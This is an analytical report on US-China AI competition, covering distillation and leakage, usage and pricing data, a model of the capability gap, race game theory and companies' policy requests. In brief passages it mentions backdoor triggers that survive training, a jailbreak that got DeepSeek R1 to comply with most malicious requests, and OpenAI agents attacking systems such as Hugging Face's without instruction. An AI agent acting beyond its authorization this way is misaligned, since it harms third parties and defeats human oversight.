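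Cloud companies also get paid whichever model their customers choose. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies. Their shareholders are taking a large risk to get that growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent to $62.4 billion over the twelve months to that quarter, compared with the previous twelve. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

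The companies furthest up the supply chain are probably in the best position to keep what they gain, because they have the fewest rivals. The market for frontier models scores about 1,150 on a concentration index. On the same index, Akimitsu gives cloud computing 1,410, the memory used in AI chips 4,174 and advanced chip packaging 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the maximum, because only one company, ASML, makes them. ASML is Dutch, and TSMC, the leading packager, is Taiwanese, so part of the money that American developers spend goes to neither the United States nor China.

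### Has leakage starved American research?

Investment has risen steeply as Chinese models have improved, whereas it should have slowed or fallen if leakage deprived American developers of the money for research. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four big companies spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024 and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. In January, they planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. They had raised that figure by July, the month Moonshot released K3, and have hardly changed it since. Microsoft has cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

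This rules out the strongest form of the prediction, in which investors stop paying for frontier models because rivals copy them. Leakage could still be doing harm that growing demand hides. If demand for American models triples and leakage takes away a fifth of the sales, developers still sell 2.4 times as much as before. Their investment would rise, but less than it would have without leakage.

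Investment also responds slowly to changes in expected income. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and Anthropic has committed to spend almost as much, so both would have to keep paying for years even if their expected income fell. Some of the spending may even be a reaction to Chinese competition, and much of it is for serving customers, not for research.

Investors could also be wrong. They overestimated the damage from R1 in January 2025 and might now be underestimating the damage from K3 and its successors.

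A better test would compare coding, the skill that distillers want most, with subjects where American models refuse to answer. If leakage matters, it should reduce prices and research budgets more in coding. No developer publishes figures that detailed. The closest evidence is that Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to the high price of computing rented at short notice. A company in that position is short of chips more than customers. This suggests that leakage has not seriously hurt the best-funded developers so far, though a smaller American start-up with only one model to sell could be doing much worse.

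### What customers save, and who loses it

The cost of using K3 depends on how much it writes as well as its list price. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 70 per cent less than Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5. But K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, roughly twice the median for other models. Taboga therefore compares the total cost of running the benchmarks, which shows the relative cost of doing the same work.

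| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 cost 57 per cent less than Fable 5 but only 29 per cent less than Sol, although its output price is half Sol's. It was less than half as fast as either. Grok 4.5, an American model, cost about a quarter as much as K3.

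Customers save a lot of money by switching to a slightly weaker Chinese model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on CNBC's reporting. In June 2026 Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive expects to save several million dollars within months.

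Lindy's saving is mostly a transfer from Anthropic, which lost the sale. Taboga cites an estimate that AI users worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by moving suitable work from closed models to open ones. Most of that would come out of the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is a poor measure of the net gain. That gain is only the computing that a more efficient model saves and the extra work that a low price attracts.

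When a customer leaves, the developer loses less than the customer used to pay. Anthropic no longer has to run Claude for Lindy, and as long as it is short of chips, it can sell that capacity to someone else. If a customer rents a Chinese open-weight model from an American cloud company, most of its new, smaller bill stays in the United States too.

Users in other countries get the same low prices without losing a domestic industry, because few of those countries have a frontier developer. Many can't afford the chips to run K3 themselves, but they can rent it or download a smaller model. A downloaded model also keeps working if a government restricts access. Fable 5's customers lost access for more than two weeks in June when the United States imposed temporary export controls.

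### How much American companies use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models handled about 66 per cent of its traffic in July 2026. For American companies alone, 许 reports that the Chinese share averaged 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and stayed above 30 per cent every week from early February 2026, peaking at 46 per cent. In a later chart on the same site, this share was 58 per cent in July.

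In the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That may be an undercount, because Yicai probably counts only the most popular models. Its similar report in September, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), assigned 61 trillion of 127 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 22 trillion to American ones, leaving a third unassigned.

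OpenRouter's data does not represent the whole market. It omits ChatGPT and Claude subscribers, as well as companies that buy directly from a developer or through their usual cloud provider. Those customers mostly use American models. It also omits companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, and counting them would raise the Chinese share. In addition, people come to a marketplace to compare prices, so OpenRouter attracts the customers most likely to switch.

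OpenRouter's shares also measure tokens rather than spending. By November, agents were sending 79 per cent of the tokens, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times, and people give that kind of job to cheap models. In 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, open models with 66 per cent of the tokens would collect about a fifth of the spending.

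American developers have lost share on OpenRouter, although use of their models there has grown. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. These models' share fell from 64 to 23 per cent because total traffic grew almost three times as fast.

Start-ups that customise a model rely on Chinese weights even more. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, cites a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. The figure would be more believable as a share of only those start-ups that use open models.

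### What American developers learn from Chinese ones

Some American developers train on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, pretrained its open-weight model Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that they trained a version of Llama on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, then improved it with GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method.

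Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model, but the terms of service for GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent use of their outputs. If Moonshot did train on Claude without permission, a skill that Anthropic paid to develop could pass to Kimi and from there, lawfully, to an American start-up. Some of the leaked research would then return to the United States, though not to Anthropic. Sequoia invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper access to American models, but its description of the rules is accurate.

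Chinese methods reach American developers as well. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large sparse expert models among open frontier developers, and says this design is now standard for leading models. Google had worked on the idea earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little to show what they have taken from DeepSeek. Nobody has put a value on such borrowing, which would be needed to estimate the net flow of research between the two countries.

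### Costs that revenue figures miss

A company that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it but may not get the next version. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they did, American products built on Qwen or Kimi would keep working but gradually fall behind. The risk is limited because customers can switch models, as Lindy did when it moved its traffic to DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Thinking Machines also publish open-weight models, so an American company could move to one of those, perhaps with some loss of quality. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data would have more work to redo.

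A developer could also train an open-weight model to misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, and having the weights isn't enough to prove that no such trigger exists. Sequoia doesn't allege that any Chinese model has one, but it notes that planted behaviour has survived further training in experiments. American customers can't inspect the weights of GPT or Claude, but they can sue the companies that sell those models. For ordinary work, running a Chinese model's weights on American servers keeps a customer's data from reaching a company subject to Chinese intelligence law, but it doesn't remove political censorship trained into the model.

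There is better evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. In tests that CAISI published in September 2025, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models. DeepSeek has since replaced that model, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. Leakage is responsible only to the extent that it made the Chinese model more capable, since DeepSeek decides how much safety training to do.

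Military use could be the greatest harm, and it is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic argues in its position on open-weight models that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. If so, the Chinese military could get better tools sooner, and that harm would not appear in American developers' sales figures.

The public evidence of Chinese military use so far is mostly papers by military researchers about training small systems on American models' outputs, a method called distillation. These papers don't show that the army relies on such systems. Some of its researchers also built on Llama, Meta's openly released model, so stopping distillation would not have stopped them. Secret programmes could be more advanced, so the possible harm ranges widely.

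American customers would also be worse off if developers responded to distillation by keeping their best models to themselves. Semafor suggests that developers might use those models to run their own software businesses, which would give them a huge advantage over almost every other company.

### Who pays for free Chinese models

Chinese start-ups have won many users but little income. According to Taboga, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, less than Anthropic took in every two days of the following quarter. Days after releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. In their listing documents, Zhipu reported a loss of 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan for the first half of 2025, and MiniMax reported a loss of $512 million on revenue of $53 million for the first nine months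 of that year. Both have grown since, but K3's release showed how easily another Chinese developer can undercut them.

Investors cover most of these losses. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a listing that would value it at about $30 billion. Alibaba and Tencent pay for their models with profits from other businesses.

The Chinese state also pays part of the cost. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, that Beijing subsidises customers' use of models, and that several local governments have put millions into open-source AI. Taboga warns that this support does not prove that any particular low price is subsidised, because good engineering and a wish to win customers can also lower prices.

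State support can even reduce profits. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that China tends to subsidise whole industries, which draws in many competitors and pushes prices down. As a result, total profits in its electric car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. If AI goes the same way, users will get most of the benefit and Chinese developers will get little.

Americans also help fund Chinese AI developers through the stock market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, counted 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, according to CSIS. Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models, is listed in the US.

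## How a close follower changes a race

Leakage affects how fast AI develops as well as who earns money from it. If Chinese developers learn from American models, faster American work speeds up Chinese work too, and American companies could spend far more without getting much further ahead. A slower American industry would also give its rivals less to learn from. So how long American developers could slow down for safety without losing their lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from leakage, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

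### A model of the gap

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why. Let G be the gap, in months of American progress at today's pace. Each month it changes by

(g − h) − λG

Here g is the leader's speed, h is the speed the follower could manage on its own, and λ is the share of the gap that leakage closes each month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of pauses in AI development, uses the same equation.

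As in the economists' growth model, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, so the gap settles at

(g − h) / λ

Two followers with different speeds and leakage rates can settle at the same distance behind the leader. Suppose the leader's speed is 1. In the high-leakage case, the follower's own speed is 0.3 and leakage closes 10 per cent of the gap each month. In the low-leakage case, its own speed is 0.65 and leakage closes 5 per cent.

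| | High leakage | Low leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the follower's progress that comes from leakage | 70% | 35% |
| Settled gap | 7 months | 7 months |
| Settled gap if leakage halves | 14 months | 14 months |
| If the leader stops | Follower draws level after 12 months | Follower draws level after 8.6 months |
| If the leader halves its speed | Gap settles at 2 months | Follower draws level after 24 months |

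Once the gap stops changing, the follower moves as fast as the leader. If American developers doubled their speed, Chinese developers would eventually double theirs too. In the high-leakage case, the gap would grow from 7 to 17 months of progress at the old pace. American developers would now cover that distance in 8.5 months, so their lead would be only six weeks longer than before. In the low-leakage case, the lead would grow to 13.5 months.

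Doubling the speed would also cost much more than twice as much if Gan is right to assume that this takes four times the research compute. When leakage is high, protecting research lengthens a lead far more than spending more on it does.

### How long a lead would survive a slowdown

If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + λG/h) / λ

months. The follower that depends more on leakage takes longer, because leakage fades as it approaches the leader and it must finish the distance at its own slow speed. If the leader only halves its speed, it still moves faster than the high-leakage follower could alone, so it stays ahead indefinitely. The low-leakage follower overtakes it.

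Measuring the gap more precisely wouldn't settle which case is closer to the truth. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more important question is what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and what comes from the United States.

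The newsletter essay *America First* points out a tension between two claims that are often made together: that Chinese developers depend on copying, and that the United States can't slow down without losing its lead. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones almost as much, though the essay calls this speculation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, similarly argues that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal.

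According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. That rule is too cautious in the simple model, where the leader can stop completely for 8.6 or 12 months before losing a seven-month lead.

The simple model keeps the follower's speed constant, but that speed would probably rise as China acquired more chips. In Gan's fuller model, computing power doubles every six months. If both countries pause for two years, the gap between them stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it by cheating falls from 12 months to under six.

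The simple model also treats leakage as a steady flow, but a thief who copied a frontier model's weights would close most of the gap in a day. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason, but still thinks the United States could afford to slow down. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American developer that had used up its lead could therefore pull ahead again, provided the United States kept its advantage in chips and nothing irreversible happened while the two developers were level.

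### The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead

In May, Anthropic forecast that action on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but it gave no calculation. The simple model can show roughly what such a lead would require. In the model, tighter chip controls reduce the follower's own speed, and action against distillation reduces leakage. The table starts with a seven-month gap in May 2026 and shows the gap 20 months later, in January 2028.

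| Change in May 2026 | High leakage | Low leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's own speed falls by a quarter | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |
| Leakage halves | 11.4 months | 9.8 months |
| Both | 12.4 months | 12.3 months |
| Leakage stops completely | 21 months | 14 months |

The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable if both policies work well and quickly. The upper end is much harder to reach. Even if all leakage had stopped in May 2026, the gap would not reach 24 months until mid-2028 in the high-leakage case and mid-2030 in the low-leakage case. The actual starting gap was also probably a little under seven months.

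The forecast assumes, among other things, that most leakage passes through routes that governments can close. If governments closed those routes, Chinese developers would still have American papers, open weights and staff trained in the United States. If distillation accounts for only a third of leakage, stopping it completely would leave the other two-thirds.

Anthropic must also assume that Chinese developers can't use their own training data and domestic chips to make up much of what they lose. If leakage halves in the high-leakage case but the follower responds by raising its own speed from 0.3 to 0.5, the gap settles at 10 months instead of 14.

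American developers have to keep going at full speed to maintain the forecast lead. A developer that slows down for safety testing gives up some of its lead, so the forecast describes the maximum time available.

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic expects this partly because AI models will increasingly help to build their successors, which favours whoever has the most compute. That could widen the capability gap, but any remaining leakage would pass some of the faster progress on to China.

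### Race models and risk-taking

Game theorists have studied how a lead affects the care that competitors take. The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety to win, and that each cut encourages the others to do the same.

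When there are two teams and both know each other's capability, the leader's safety in equilibrium is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and win. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead doubles or the enmity halves, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

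Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They found that more knowledge increased the danger. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win.

In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI, reached a more qualified result. In their model, information makes a race safer when it shows that the competitors are far apart, and more dangerous when it shows that they are close. They also found that risk usually rises when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. By their reasoning, an index showing a two-year American lead might calm both sides, whereas one showing a four-month lead could alarm them.

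These results support Anthropic's claim that neck-and-neck competition discourages caution, but they don't show that a longer lead over China would be enough. The leader cares about its distance from the runner-up, whoever that is. For Anthropic, that is usually another American company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the United States extended its lead over China to two years, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to worry about each other unless they agreed to slow down together.

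Sharing the danger doesn't necessarily make competitors careful either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a cancellation effect. A country that expects its rival to build a dangerous system anyway faces the danger whether it races or not, so the danger cancels out of its decision, leaving only the wish to win. The effect is weaker if racing adds to the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress creates a common risk of disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Developers in both countries keep some models to themselves.

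In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea that a country should sacrifice safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this idea depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that the resulting lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes the country more secure.

His evidence against lasting leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentage gaps exaggerate convergence, and American developers have kept a lead of several months since. But the simple model supports part of his argument. If deregulation gives the leader a one-off burst of speed, leakage removes half of the extra lead in about seven months in the high-leakage case and 14 in the low-leakage case. A permanent increase in speed would do more,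 though with diminishing effect. The model does not cover whether regulation slows companies down.

### Time for caution, or a reason to hurry

Developers with a lead could use it to slow down and make their models safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that extra time would help because researchers learn about safety partly by studying existing models, and slower progress gives them longer to study each generation.

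Anthropic forecasts a lead of about a year or two, which is more than the United States usually has. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so no realistic American lead would be enough without an international agreement. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly safety research can succeed, which does not depend on the size of the lead.

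A long lead might also make China race harder. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Chinese state media already interpret American caution as hostile. When Amodei and others called for slower development, Qi's Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw the debate as a way to contain China and preserve American dominance. Anthropic argues instead that a large lead improves the prospects for talks with China on safety.

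A short lead creates its own danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

A little experimental evidence suggests that the leader and the follower respond differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move brought a higher immediate reward but a growing chance of a setback after winning. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

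Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. They also became less careful after an opponent had taken a risk, which was the clearest pattern in the data. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the effect of being ahead was statistically borderline. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries. Still, the results suggest that both readings of a lead could be right, with the leader becoming more careful and the follower less careful.

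Whether that makes the world safer depends partly on whether the first country to build very advanced AI can then prevent a disaster in the other. In Gan's scenario, if it can, a 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If it can't, the follower's own development remains a danger, and the same pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent. The scenario assumes that racing is extremely dangerous, so the direction of these results is more useful than the numbers.

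The timing of a slowdown also matters. If the leader slows down only when the danger becomes high, the follower can catch up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. In Gan's scenario, such a rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, even when the first country to finish can protect both.

The follower is less dangerous if it learns about safety from the leader. If it adopts half of the leader's progress in safety research, the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause falls from 94 to 47 per cent. An American developer that wants to keep its training methods from Chinese competitors therefore has good reason to share its safety research with them, at least where that research wouldn't also make their models more capable.

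## What American developers ask of government, and why

American AI companies cite Chinese competition to support conflicting requests. OpenAI has used it to ask for lighter regulation, Anthropic for tighter controls on chips, and Nvidia for looser ones. Since September 2026, the heads of several developers have also backed a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would slow down only as far as the American lead permits. Most of these requests would help the company making them, but a few would cost it money.

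### Lighter rules, to stay ahead

In March 2025, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI sent the White House its advice for a national AI plan. It argued that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal officials, and to defend training on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't. It also proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that endangered users' privacy or security.

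All of this suited OpenAI. Newspapers and authors were suing it over its training data, state laws would have added to its costs, and a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead. Both Chinese competition and the US administration had changed in between, and the new administration was far less keen on regulation.

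Chinese developers also need official clearance, which weakens the argument that strict American rules would hand China the lead. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess them for security, including political content, before launch. DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the frontier under that system. American safety testing might cause longer delays than Chinese censorship does, but the companies that warn of losing the lead rarely try to show that it would.

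In a February 2026 memo to the House China committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation and described the practice as free-riding on American research. OpenAI can close accounts and sue, but neither does much against a company in China that works through resellers, so OpenAI would benefit from government help.

Google's requests reflect its wider range of businesses. In its March 2025 submission, it asked for federal rules to override state ones and for freedom to train on copyrighted data, much as OpenAI did. But Google also rents out computing power around the world, and it complained that the previous administration's chip export rules disproportionately burdened American cloud providers.

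Google shares information about suspected distillation campaigns with OpenAI and Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum. This requires little of them and helps all three, because a distiller shut out by one developer can move to another.

Some backers of lighter AI regulation spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. The group promised to oppose policies that it said would let China overtake the United States in AI, by which it mostly meant state regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports safety rules and chip controls.

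### Tighter controls, to slow China

Two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for "strong export controls" on chips in The Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025).

After R1 came out, many people concluded that the existing controls had failed. Amodei replied in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published later that month. The argument had four steps:

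1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls by roughly a factor of four each year, so a cheap model is what one would expect. DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.
2. Developers spend the savings on training better models, so they want as many chips as before.
3. AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would need millions of chips.
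4. If export controls keep China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a time.

Amodei told Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that the essay was a response to people who had not followed the field and had misread DeepSeek's low costs.

The essay took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and it accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument. Anthropic therefore wanted chip controls before it made its public case about distillation. This could mean that the company has been consistent, or that it settled on the policy first and has added reasons since.

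In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic made three groups of requests to the US government. The first was to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The second was to punish distillation, make clear that it is illegal, and help American developers share information about it. The third was to promote American chips and models abroad, to deny Chinese companies the foothold they need to compete on price.

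Anthropic argues that chip export controls would also help limit distillation, because a distiller still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. It plays down the risk that the controls will push China into making its own chips. In an analysis it cites, Huawei's total output of computing power is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and falls to 2 per cent in 2027.

Every part of this programme would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls raise its Chinese competitors' costs and leave more chips for other buyers while Anthropic is short of them. Action against distillation protects its research. Under export promotion, American diplomats would help sell Claude, among other products.

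In mid-July, as Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3, Anthropic again urged tighter controls and said that Chinese competitors were closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. A month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

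The urgency of these requests depends on a forecast whose date has slipped. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven assumptions in the May paper, starting with the idea that the next two years will decide the contest. In January 2025 Amodei expected the decisive systems in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic gave the date as 2028. AI has advanced quickly enough that a delay of a year or so doesn't discredit the forecast. But if the date keeps slipping, the long-run drawbacks of controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, should be given more weight.

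### Open trade and open models

Nvidia wants looser export controls, which would let it sell many more chips, and says they would serve the same goal as tighter ones. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said they had helped to cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from nearly 95 per cent to 50, and had given Chinese chipmakers both customers and a reason to improve. Huang argues that American technology will remain the standard if the world's developers, including those in China, build on American chips.

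Anthropic and Nvidia have argued in public about chip smuggling. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in a false pregnancy bump and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Smuggling cases since then, including one involving $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, suggest that Anthropic was right about the problem.

In a July 2024 letter arguing for open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that closing models wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them anyway, and would mainly deny them to start-ups and universities. He added that Meta could release its models openly because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. A year later, as Meta was spending heavily to build more advanced AI, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

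Start-up investors also tend to favour open models. Bill Gurley, of the venture capital firm Benchmark, warned in 2023 that large AI companies were seeking regulation because open models threatened them. Benchmark's portfolio depends on young companies being able to build cheaply, and in 2025 it led an investment in Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

Start-ups that build on Chinese models have urged President Trump not to ban the models. China is mainly a supplier to these companies, and a ban would raise their costs and send some of their spending back to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lindy, for example, expects to save several million dollars by moving to DeepSeek.

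### A slowdown limited by the lead

Employees of AI developers asked for coordinated pacing before their employers did. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed a statement in favour of it. Many of them presumably owned shares in their employers, which could lose value in a slowdown.

On 12 September Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

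The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Other companies responded within hours. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters, and notes that Nvidia's Huang had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia's sales depend on developers wanting more computing power, so a slowdown threatens Nvidia more directly than it threatens the developers. Trump rejected the idea as a gift to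 China.

Amodei's essay addresses that objection by saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Beyond that point, he writes, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. The essay also asks for a slowdown at home, and the tighter restrictions on China would give American developers time for it.

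Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. He argues that Chinese developers would run loss-of-control risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about safety. Anthropic had offered some in May, when it wrote that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. That is relevant, though it shows more about what companies publish than about how careful they are. Shultz has a stronger case against the American half of Amodei's sentence, because the same essay describes the attack by OpenAI's agents and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

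Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but finds the military argument incomplete. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because a country also needs factories, minerals, engineers and trained units, and China is strong in several of these. Bauschard also notices that in the essay, Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he discusses China.

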